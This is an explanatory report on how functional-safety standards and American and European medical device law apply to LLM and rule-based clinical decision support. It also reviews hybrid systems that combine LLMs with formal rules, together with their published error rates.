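A transformer has devices that disconnect it when something goes badly wrong, such as a relay that reacts when gas collects quickly. Engineers call this a safety function. They usually use gas-ratio diagnosis only as advice about maintenance, and IEC describes its results as guidance that needs engineering judgement.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. Functions that seldom have to act must fail dangerously in fewer than 1 in 10 of the times they are needed to meet level 1, and in fewer than 1 in 10,000 to meet level 4. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets level 4 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. In practice, developers rely heavily on prescribed methods of specifying, reviewing and testing software, which favours programs whose design people can inspect.

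The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. This advice predates LLMs, and the accompanying description refers to systems with rules derived from a specification, so the warning applies even to programs whose rules people can read.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against errors by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three groups by whether developers can meet existing safety standards, can meet them only with additional methods, or have no known way to meet them. A small fixed decision table could plausibly go in the first group, while an LLM that decided by itself when to disconnect a transformer would very likely belong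 in the last.

Nemko, a testing and certification company, describes TR 5469 as informative guidance, which is not binding, and as a foundation for a successor, TS 22440. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* shows that the successor keeps the same three uses of AI and adds guidance on processes and system designs. The third part of TS 22440, a set of worked examples, was a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

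LLMs have a realistic role when a conventional safety function guards against their errors. An LLM could read a transformer's records and recommend a repair, while a relay stays ready to disconnect the transformer whatever the LLM advises. Engineers would then have to prove a very low failure rate only for the relay. This works because a transformer has a measurable danger sign and is fairly safe when switched off. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home often has no comparable danger sign or safe option.

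## Medical device law: tests of whether a clinician can check the reasons

For some medical software, American law relies on the doctor to guard against bad advice. If the doctor can check the reasons for a program's recommendations, the program may not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. European law has no such exemption.

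### Four conditions in American law

Software for diagnosis or treatment normally counts as a medical device. Congress made an exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 for software that meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
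3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables them to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

The conditions concern what the software is for, not how well it works. A program that fails one is a device. It can still be sold, but its maker may first have to show FDA that it is safe and effective. If software meets the first three conditions, its maker can therefore avoid having to prove performance by making the software's reasons reviewable.

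The first condition depends mainly on what data the program analyzes, rather than on whether people can read the program. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), treats a file of a patient's genetic variants as a pattern. Exomiser would therefore fail the condition when it ranks genes from DNA, however clearly it shows its scores, but could pass when it uses only coded symptoms.

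### What FDA changed in 2026

FDA's guidance is not binding, but developers use it to judge whether they need clearance. The agency revised it in January 2026. The main changes from the 2022 version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* concern conditions 3 and 4:

| Question | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the software give one answer instead of a list? | No, it fails condition 3 | It still fails, but FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
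| Can it give a risk score for a disease? | No, it fails condition 3 | FDA will not enforce the rules for some scores, such as the risk of future heart problems |
| Can it support urgent decisions? | No, it fails conditions 3 and 4 | No, it fails condition 4, and FDA's examples say "3 or 4" |
| What must the maker explain about the method? | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |

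FDA preferred lists in 2022 mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a computer's suggestion. It thought doctors would accept a single answer more readily than a list. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 far more often when it was at the top of a list than when it appeared alone.

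Lawyers objected to the 2022 reading on other grounds. King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argues that software meets the third condition if it simply supports or provides recommendations, so FDA had no basis for excluding single answers or risk scores. FDA still holds that software giving a single answer fails the condition, but chooses not to act in some cases. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA can withdraw this leniency at any time.

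The new line is also unclear. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement, but not if it predicts events in the next 24 hours. FDA does not say how it will treat predictions that fall between these time frames. The National Law Review notes that FDA also does not explain how it will decide that only one option is clinically appropriate.

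Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, because most of the old policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger are more worried, because they think software that offers doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated it.

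### Three programs under the test

Here is how the 2026 guidance seems to apply to a hospital rule that warns when a dose is too high for a patient's kidney function, to DXplain, and to an LLM that lists possible diagnoses with links to its sources. FDA might decide differently in an actual case.

| Condition | Dose warning | DXplain | LLM that cites sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Passes, because it uses a laboratory result already in the record | Passes, because a doctor types in the findings | Passes with text, fails if it reads a scan |
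| 2. Medical information | Passes | Passes | Disputed |
| 3. Recommendations to professionals | Passes as a warning | Passes, because it gives a ranked list | Passes if it gives doctors a list |
| 4. Reviewable basis | Passes if the decision is not urgent | Probably passes if the decision is not urgent | Disputed |

The dose warning is the easiest case. FDA lists similar alerts as exempt, including one that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. The software can show the doctor the kidney result, the threshold and the guideline behind it. If it also names one correct dose, it depends on FDA's leniency toward software that gives a single answer.

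A readable rule can still count as a device. A simple formula that tells a patient with diabetes how much insulin to inject fails condition 3 because the user is not a professional, and condition 4 because the patient needs the answer quickly. NHS Pathways would fail both conditions in the United States, because its users are patients and advisers without clinical training, and many calls are urgent.

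It is less clear whether DXplain meets condition 4, because a doctor cannot easily work through all the weights behind a ranking. FDA does not seem to require that. It asks for a plain-language account of the inputs, the general approach, the data and the validation results, along with relevant information about the patient. In one of its examples, a program trained on 100,000 mammography cases fails because its maker does not disclose the inputs, the main variables behind each recommendation, or enough about the data. FDA does not object to the training itself, and lists machine learning among the approaches a maker can summarise.

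Whether an LLM meets this requirement depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical evidence for a recommendation, a doctor who can open the cited guideline and compare it with the patient's results has what the law requires. But "basis" could also mean whatever led the software to make the recommendation, which an LLM's stated reasons may not accurately describe.

FDA's examples fit the first meaning better. A program that ranks cancer drugs passes if it gives the doctor the full reports of the clinical studies and identifies the studies that best match the patient. A program that ranks depression treatments fails because it does neither. An LLM could do both, if the studies exist and it describes them accurately. But FDA also says that doctors benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient, and this is much harder to explain for an LLM.

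Training data cause a second problem. FDA's leniency about single answers doesn't extend to software that makes a specific diagnosis from information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. An LLM that cites a good guideline may also have drawn on text from a web forum. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* advises makers of LLM products to consider whether doctors can get enough access to the training data to review the software's output independently. No doctor could read all of the data, so a strict version of this requirement would exclude every large model.

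Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says it is unclear whether broad tools such as OpenEvidence are devices, exempt software or neither. Users can ask these tools about anything, even if the maker states a narrow purpose. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, found that two popular LLMs readily gave device-like decision support in a range of scenarios. The FDA says that software giving patients medical recommendations meets the definition of a device, yet MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots fall outside the FDA's purview.

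### Which expert systems count as AI in Europe

European law asks two separate questions: is the program a medical device, and is it an AI system?

The first depends on the software's purpose. In the *Snitem* case in 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. A dose warning that is exempt in the United States can therefore be a regulated device in Europe, even though any doctor could check the reasons for it.

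The Medical Device Regulation then classifies software by the harm a bad decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or an operation, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent certifier, called a notified body, must assess software in all three classes. Neither the class nor the need for assessment depends on whether the software contains rules or a neural network.

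The AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs. Recital 12 includes systems that infer from knowledge people have encoded. This seems to cover MYCIN, even though people wrote all its rules and the same recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI.

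MYCIN would therefore count as AI, and DXplain very probably would too, because both draw conclusions from a store of expert knowledge. A single rule that compares a dose with a threshold probably would not. It is unclear whether programs such as ONCOCIN, which had no weights but chained many rules together, would count. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Still, a company cannot assume that replacing an LLM with an expert system will take it outside the Act.

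An AI system that is itself a medical device is "high-risk" if it needs assessment by a notified body, as the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains. That covers AI in classes IIa, IIb and III. The maker does not have to use readable rules, but must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records, and enable people to oversee the system and interpret its output.

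These duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Device law still applies in the meantime.

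### The certificate for Prof. Valmed

European law does not bar LLMs from clinical decision support. In April 2025, a notified body's class IIb certification of the LLM-based Prof. Valmed was announced by VDE (2025), a German technical association that helped with the project. VDE called it the first AI-supported tool for clinical decision support to reach that class. Five months later, Infermedica (2025) announced a class IIb certificate for its medical guidance platform. The company's best-known engine is Bayesian, so very different technologies can be certified in the same class.

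To get such a certificate, a company needs a quality management system, a file documenting the software's design, risks and tests, and a plan for monitoring it after release. It also needs a clinical evaluation. European guidance divides this into three questions for software:

1. Is there good evidence that the output is related to the patient's condition?
2. Does the software reliably produce the correct output from its inputs?
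3. Does the output achieve the intended clinical benefit in the patients and setting it is meant for?

The company can answer with published research, tests on existing records or new clinical studies. The regulation generally requires a clinical investigation for class III and implantable devices, but not for class IIb software. Companies also do not have to publish a summary of the clinical evidence for such software, so outsiders often cannot tell what persuaded the certifier.

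The certificate therefore shows that Prof. Valmed met the legal requirements, not that using it makes doctors more accurate. The ALLIANCE trial, whose results appeared the following year, found no such improvement.

American regulators have moved more slowly. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, which includes LLMs. However, Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app in which an LLM talks to patients. A fixed algorithm sets the insulin dose, so the FDA may not count the app as a generative AI device.

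### Reviewable reasons or proof of performance?

The best argument for a reviewability condition is that a hospital may have hundreds of small rules and could not run a trial for each one. If Brigham and Women's Hospital had needed clearance to replace the outdated code in its amiodarone alert, the repair would have taken much longer than a day. An industry coalition described by Healthcare Dive proposed deciding when lighter regulation is reasonable by asking whether the user can understand the clinical basis of the advice, whether the user could make the decision without the software, and whether there is time to think. When all three answers are yes, a competent person has a real chance to catch a mistake.

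But the condition doesn't catch missing warnings. That same amiodarone alert would probably have met all four conditions throughout the years it failed, because a doctor can't review a warning that never appears. Only testing or monitoring would reveal the fault, and FDA doesn't require either for exempt software.

Performance tests would catch faults like this if they included the affected patients. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on performance testing for generative AI. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares the approach to the way doctors qualify. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that a device would first take standard tests of its knowledge, analysis and safety, then face a check closer to practice. For example, the maker could run it silently alongside doctors, have it talk to actors playing patients, or study it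 in real care.

The amount of testing would depend on the risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says FDA would consider both how much the software does by itself and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper is not guidance and does not change policy.

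This approach also has gaps. The pneumonia network would have passed a test on past records despite the asthma problem. Showing that dangerous errors are very rare takes tens of thousands of cases, and a maker that updates its LLM may have to repeat much of the work. Lenz adds that FDA has not explained how a maker should specify acceptable performance for a product whose outputs vary, which the maker must do before choosing a pass mark.

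The choice also affects who is responsible for errors. A reviewability condition depends on doctors to do the checking. They can check a kidney threshold against a guideline in seconds, but they cannot find out during an appointment how often an LLM misses meningitis. Provider groups told FDA in October 2026 that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

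Lawmakers could also require developers to prove that doctors can check the reasons for a recommendation. FDA now says only that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet condition 4. The agency could ask developers to give doctors a mix of right and wrong recommendations, with the usual explanations, and count how many wrong ones the doctors reject. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations would probably have done badly on such a test, since they did not help the radiologists in Spitzer's study reject wrong diagnoses.

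## Systems that combine language models with rules

A hybrid system might have the advantages of both rules and LLMs, since much of the case for rules concerns how a system decides and much of the case for LLMs concerns what it can read. UpDoc, the diabetes app, divides the work between an LLM and a fixed algorithm. Feldman and colleagues have proposed a similar division for DXplain, while DeepRare leaves the final decision to an LLM. How much of a hybrid system people can still read and predict depends on which part of the work the LLM does.

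### From a patient's record to a list of tests

Before cancer treatment starts, a patient usually needs scans, laboratory tests and sometimes genetic tests. Many patients learn at their first visit to an oncologist that some of these are missing, and then wait several more weeks for results. Family doctors could order the tests earlier, but the guidelines are hard to keep up with. The main American alliance of cancer centres publishes nearly 90 of them and updated them more than 200 times in a single year.

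Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Is What We Want*, describe a hybrid called the Large Language Expert, which the company Color Health built to find the missing tests. OpenAI's o1 model first turns a guideline into logical rules, and experts check them. This happens once per guideline. For each patient, the system then works like this:

1. An LLM reads the records, including notes and scanned documents, and answers a list of questions such as "Does patient have positive lymph nodes?" Each answer is yes, no or unknown, and comes with an explanation and the sentences the LLM cites for it.
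2. A clinician reviews the answers and corrects any that are wrong.
3. An ordinary program applies the rules to the answers and lists the recommended tests.
4. An LLM writes a short explanation of each recommendation, and the system marks the test as done or missing.
5. The clinician reviews the list and can add, remove or change items.

A hospital can add its own rules to the national ones. If two recommendations conflict, the system follows the higher-priority rule or leaves the decision to the clinician. Al-Dajani and colleagues warn that a local rule could accidentally override part of a national one, the kind of fault that ONCOCIN's checker was built to find. The system also keeps old versions of the rules, so an auditor can judge past care by the guideline in force at the time.

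### One wrong age

Suppose a 56-year-old woman has just learned that she has breast cancer. One of the rules, simplified, is: IF the patient has breast cancer AND was younger than 65 at diagnosis, THEN offer a multigene panel. This panel tests for inherited variants that raise the risk of cancer.

| | Record read correctly | Age misread |
|---|---|---|
| Does she have breast cancer? | Yes | Yes |
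| Was she younger than 65 at diagnosis? | Yes | No |
| Do both conditions hold? | Yes | No |
| Result | Offer the gene test | No gene test |

The patient is invented, but in the study the LLM concluded that a 56-year-old was over 65, and the system used an age limit of 65 when recommending this test.

The rule is correct and the program applied it correctly. A trace would accurately show that the second condition failed. The mistake leaves out a recommendation, so the doctor has nothing to question, as with the missing drug alerts in Boston. If the woman carries a harmful variant, her surgeon may plan the operation without knowing about it, and her relatives may not learn that they should be tested.

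Rules that need more facts are more exposed to such errors. If the LLM reads each fact correctly with probability r, and its errors are independent, it reads all k facts in a rule correctly with probability

rᵏ

The doctor in the study found genuine errors in 1.3% of the answers. At that rate, at least one fact would be wrong 6.3% of the time for a rule that uses five facts and 12.3% of the time for a rule that uses ten. Not every misreading changes the result. For example, the woman's age would not matter to this rule if she did not have breast cancer.

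### What "over 95%" measures

Color tested the system on the records of 100 patients from the University of California, San Francisco, half with breast cancer and half with colon cancer. The system processed each patient's records twice, first those up to the diagnosis and then all those up to the start of treatment. A primary care doctor employed by Color reviewed the output.

| | Facts | Recommended tests |
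|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,532 | 2,971 |
| Changed by the doctor | 260 (2.1%) | 135 (4.5%) |
| Genuine errors by the system | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Mistakes by the doctor | 0.1% | 0.3% |

(The other 0.7% of the changes to facts were due to the way the study data had been formatted, for example with placeholders for identifying details.)

The reported accuracy of over 95% is the share of items that this one doctor left unchanged. No other doctor independently decided which tests were right, so any error this doctor missed was counted as correct. The doctor had also reviewed the facts first, and the system is designed to pass those corrections to the rules, so the 95.5% for recommended tests is probably the system's accuracy with a doctor's help.

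The figure also counts recommendations, not patients. Each run produced about 15 recommendations. If 4.2% were wrong and the errors fell at random, nearly half the runs would contain at least one error. The share would be lower if errors clustered in a few difficult patients. Al-Dajani and colleagues say the system is not accurate enough to work without a clinician.

Some of the errors were harmless. Faulty date calculations caused 47% of the valid corrections to recommendations, but in the published example, the explanation gave a woman's age as 62 instead of 55, and the recommendation was still right because both ages are under 65. In another 39% of the corrections, the system had followed the guideline and the doctor disagreed. For one patient, it recommended a PET-CT scan because kidney failure and an enlarged heart suggested that organs were involved, but the doctor removed the scan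 because neither problem came from the cancer. The study classes this as clinical judgement, though it could also be called a misreading of the record.

Of the valid corrections to facts, 40% were for unsupported conclusions, such as deciding that a woman was past menopause because she was over 50. Date errors accounted for 37%, and badly worded questions for 23%. The date errors should be the easiest to eliminate, because a few lines of ordinary code can subtract a date of birth from a date of diagnosis, and the designers plan to add this.

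### A guideline as a tree of questions

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives the LLM a larger role. One LLM converts a guideline into a decision tree, which people then check. During conversion, the LLM sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet. A program then follows the tree and asks GPT-4o one yes-or-no question at a time, such as "Does the patient have a thunderclap headache?" If the guideline requires two features out of three, the program asks about each feature and counts the yes answers. It logs every answer, but no clinician reviews the answers while it runs.

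The researchers ran the system five times on 323 invented patient notes:

| Guideline | Notes | Patients who needed referral | Referrals missed | Correct pathway, averaged over pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 128 | 98 | 0 | 53% |
| Lower back pain | 99 | 99 | 0 | 70% |
| Prostate cancer | 96 | 91 | 0 | 80% |

The system missed no referrals, but a program that referred everyone would also have missed none. In the headache test, 82% of the system's referrals were correct, which implies that it referred about 21 of the 30 patients who did not need a referral. Deng and colleagues attribute these unnecessary referrals mainly to negative statements such as "denies neurological deficits". The tree puts the most urgent questions first, so one false "yes" near the top sends the patient to a specialist before the program reaches the later questions.

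The system did better on prostate cancer, where many questions compare a blood test result with a threshold. On back pain, it had trouble with timing, such as distinguishing a first episode within 12 weeks from pain that had not improved after one to six weeks. The log makes such patterns easy to find because it shows which question the LLM got wrong.

Real notes would probably be harder than the test notes, which another LLM wrote from the same trees. For one test note, the published instructions required the LLM to state outright that the patient had a thunderclap headache. Three clinicians reviewed only ten notes for each guideline.

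A system that followed guidelines perfectly would still leave some patients without useful advice. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* tested an LLM system for blood cancers with and without its sources of information. With guideline flowcharts alone, its recommendations reached 100% concordance for standard first treatments but only 20% for advanced cases. When the researchers added earlier patients' cases, published research and other context, concordance on the advanced cases rose to 80%. Guidelines are least specific about patients who have already had several treatments, so reading them more accurately would not have closed this gap.

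### Rules that patient data must support

An LLM can also help write the rules and then play no part in using them. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, built a program called AgentScore that produces short checklists for predicting outcomes such as death in hospital:

1. An LLM proposes rules in a restricted format. It sees descriptions of the data and summary statistics, but no individual patient's record.
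2. An ordinary program tests each rule on patient data. It discards rules that predict the outcome poorly or overlap too much with rules it has already kept.
3. A second LLM rejects rules that make no medical sense.
4. A third LLM combines the remaining rules into checklists, and the program keeps the one that performs best on the data.

One of the resulting checklists predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease. It uses FEV₁, the amount of air a person can force out in one second. A patient scores one point for each of these:

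- FEV₁ has fallen by at least 15% from its best value in five years.
- FEV₁ is at most 50% of the value expected for a healthy person.
- FEV₁ is at most 30% of that value.
- The patient has needed intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home.

Two points mean high risk. A doctor can apply this rule from memory and can see that anyone with an FEV₁ of 30% or less is at high risk, because they meet both the second and third conditions.

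Across eight prediction tasks, AgentScore's checklists averaged an AUC of 0.71. An LLM that wrote checklists without the testing steps scored only 0.59, not much better than guessing, so most of the predictive value came from checking the LLM's ideas against data. Logistic regression scored 0.72 and a decision tree 0.73, so the simpler checklist format lost little accuracy. AgentScore also beat two established intensive-care scores when the researchers tested it on patients from a different institution. But an AUC of 0.71 is modest, and on the hardest task AgentScore scored only 0.59.

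Data can also support a dangerous rule. The asthma rule fitted the Pittsburgh records, so it could have passed AgentScore's tests. AgentScore's second LLM might have rejected the rule as implausible or generated a justification for it. The finished checklist is short enough for a lung specialist to check every line.

In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM writes an entire rule program in Python. The LLM starts with statistics from the training data and its own medical knowledge, then makes small edits in response to the program's errors. The system saves every valid version. Xu and colleagues report that the rules predicted about as well as leading methods, with the clearest advantage when there were few patients or the outcome was rare. If a hospital introduces a new blood test or stops using an old one, the LLM can revise the existing rules instead of starting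 again, though the researchers have tried this only in a simulation. This could reduce the maintenance work that burdened MYCIN and DXplain, but someone would still have to review each revision.

### Rules written in one attempt

LLM-written rules did worse in a study that gave the models no chance to revise them. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the training data from a public dataset of 303 patients and asked each model once for a short list of IF-THEN rules. Claude's rules were right for 80.3% of the test patients and GPT-4o's for 70.5%. A random forest was right for 90.2%, and the least accurate of the ordinary machine-learning models for 86.9%.

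These percentages fit a test set of 61 patients, so the random forest got only six more right than Claude's rules. The comparison may also be unfair, because the ordinary models and the rules were probably not tested on the same patients, although the paper says they were. The published figures imply that 29 test patients had heart disease when the researchers scored the ordinary models, but 33 when they scored the rules.

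A more serious problem is that some of the rules contradict medical knowledge. One of GPT-4o's rules predicts no heart disease when an exercise test shows large ST depression, a drop in part of the heart's electrical signal that doctors regard as a sign that the heart muscle is short of blood. Claude's list contains a similar rule. The most likely explanation is that the labels for "disease" and "no disease" were reversed in the copy of the data the researchers used. If so, rules with a measured accuracy of 80% would classify most patients with heart disease as healthy.

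A cardiologist could spot this quickly, but the accuracy scores would not show it, and it would be much harder to notice in a random forest. Alaswad and colleagues say the rules match medical intuition but did not formally assess whether they were clinically valid. They had also told the LLMs not to use outside medical knowledge, which may explain why both models' rules followed the labels.

### Updating what experts wrote

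Updating an existing set of rules should be easier than writing a new one, because people can compare the old and new versions. *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Matches Expert Algorithms in Cancer* (2026) found that AI could reliably update decision pathways for pain, fatigue and depression in people with cancer, and match experts' recommendations. The AI's errors were omissions rather than unsafe advice.

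An updated pathway can still be unsafe because of what it omits, even if every line in it is correct. For example, the AI might drop the question about suicidal thoughts when updating a depression pathway. Software that highlights every deletion would reveal that omission, but not a failure to add a step that new research supports. Agreement with experts also does not show that patients' symptoms improve.

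### What stays readable

The LLM can also come first, with rules checking its conclusions. In XPS 2, Laczkovich's design for diagnosing equipment faults, an LLM proposes possible faults and a rule-based controller tests them using formal rules and trusted tools. For a power transformer, the controller could compare a proposed fault with the gas ratios. These checks could stop a wrong diagnosis, but they could not supply a fault that the LLM never suggested.

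Each division of labour leaves different parts open to inspection:

| What the LLM does | What people can read | What is predictable | What needs testing on real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts facts for rules to use | The rules, the facts and the cited sentences | The recommended tests, once the facts are settled | How often the LLM misreads or overlooks a fact |
| Answers the questions in a guideline tree | The tree and the log of answers | The route through the tree, once the answers are settled | Each type of answer, especially about timing and absent symptoms |
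| Proposes rules for data to test | The finished rules | The result for any set of measurements | Whether the rules predict outcomes in other hospitals and later years |
| Updates experts' pathways | The old and new versions | The advice for any set of findings, once experts approve a version | Whether the update left anything out, and whether patients benefit |
| Proposes faults for rules to check | The checks and their results | Whether a given fault passes, if the measurements are the same | How often the LLM fails to suggest the right fault |

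Testing an LLM that only extracts facts is also easier than testing one that makes a complete diagnosis. The answer to "Is the patient younger than 65 years old?" is usually somewhere in the record, so a tester can check it without waiting for an autopsy or a specialist's opinion. The 100 patients in Color's study provided over 12,000 such answers. These answers are not independent tests, however, because one badly written record can cause several errors.

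### Unearned confidence in the reading step

A rule layer could make people trust the LLM's reading more than they should. "Younger than 65: no" looks like a database entry, and applying a formal rule to it makes the conclusion look proven. A doctor might question a mistake in a paragraph of LLM reasoning but accept the same mistake in a list of facts. In OncLive's *Emphasizing the Importance of Vigilance When Using AI in Oncology* (2026), the oncologist Matthew Kurian warns of automation bias and urges clinicians to verify AI output before they trust it.

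The designers of the Large Language Expert reply that clinicians can check each fact, along with the sentences cited for it, before the rules use it. A correction carries through to every recommendation that depends on that fact. Checking individual facts has an advantage over reviewing a finished diagnosis, because confirming a patient's age is much easier than judging whether a whole argument is sound.

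The short time spent on these checks weakens the reply. For breast cancer, each run produced about 89 facts, and the doctor took a median of 5.2 minutes to approve them. That is about 3.5 seconds per fact, too little to read most of the cited sentences. Citations also help less when the LLM has overlooked something, since the relevant sentence may be on a page it did not cite. The study did not measure how many errors the doctor missed. Researchers could measure this by planting wrong facts and counting how many the clinicians corrected.

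Al-Dajani and colleagues suggest adding confidence scores so that clinicians can concentrate on doubtful answers. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) took a similar approach to treatment recommendations for lung cancer, using the consistency of a model's answers to help estimate whether a recommendation was right. The scores had an AUC of 0.804, so if one right and one wrong recommendation were picked at random, the wrong one would score higher about a fifth of the time. Scores like these could help a doctor decide which recommendations to check first, but the doctor would still need to check the others.

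A system can also use fixed rules to read clinical notes. In *Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System*, Shi and Bucher (2025) used two open LLMs only to help build rules that search the notes for signs of infection after surgery. The LLMs found 98% and 99% of the passages that human reviewers had marked. Only 8% to 10% of the passages they selected were among those marked, though many of the others contained useful clues. The LLMs also suggested search terms that covered every passage found by the existing rules. The finished program would read a given note the same way every time, without an LLM. But the suggested terms fell far short of the rules that people had refined by hand, and a fixed list of terms can miss a description that nobody anticipated.
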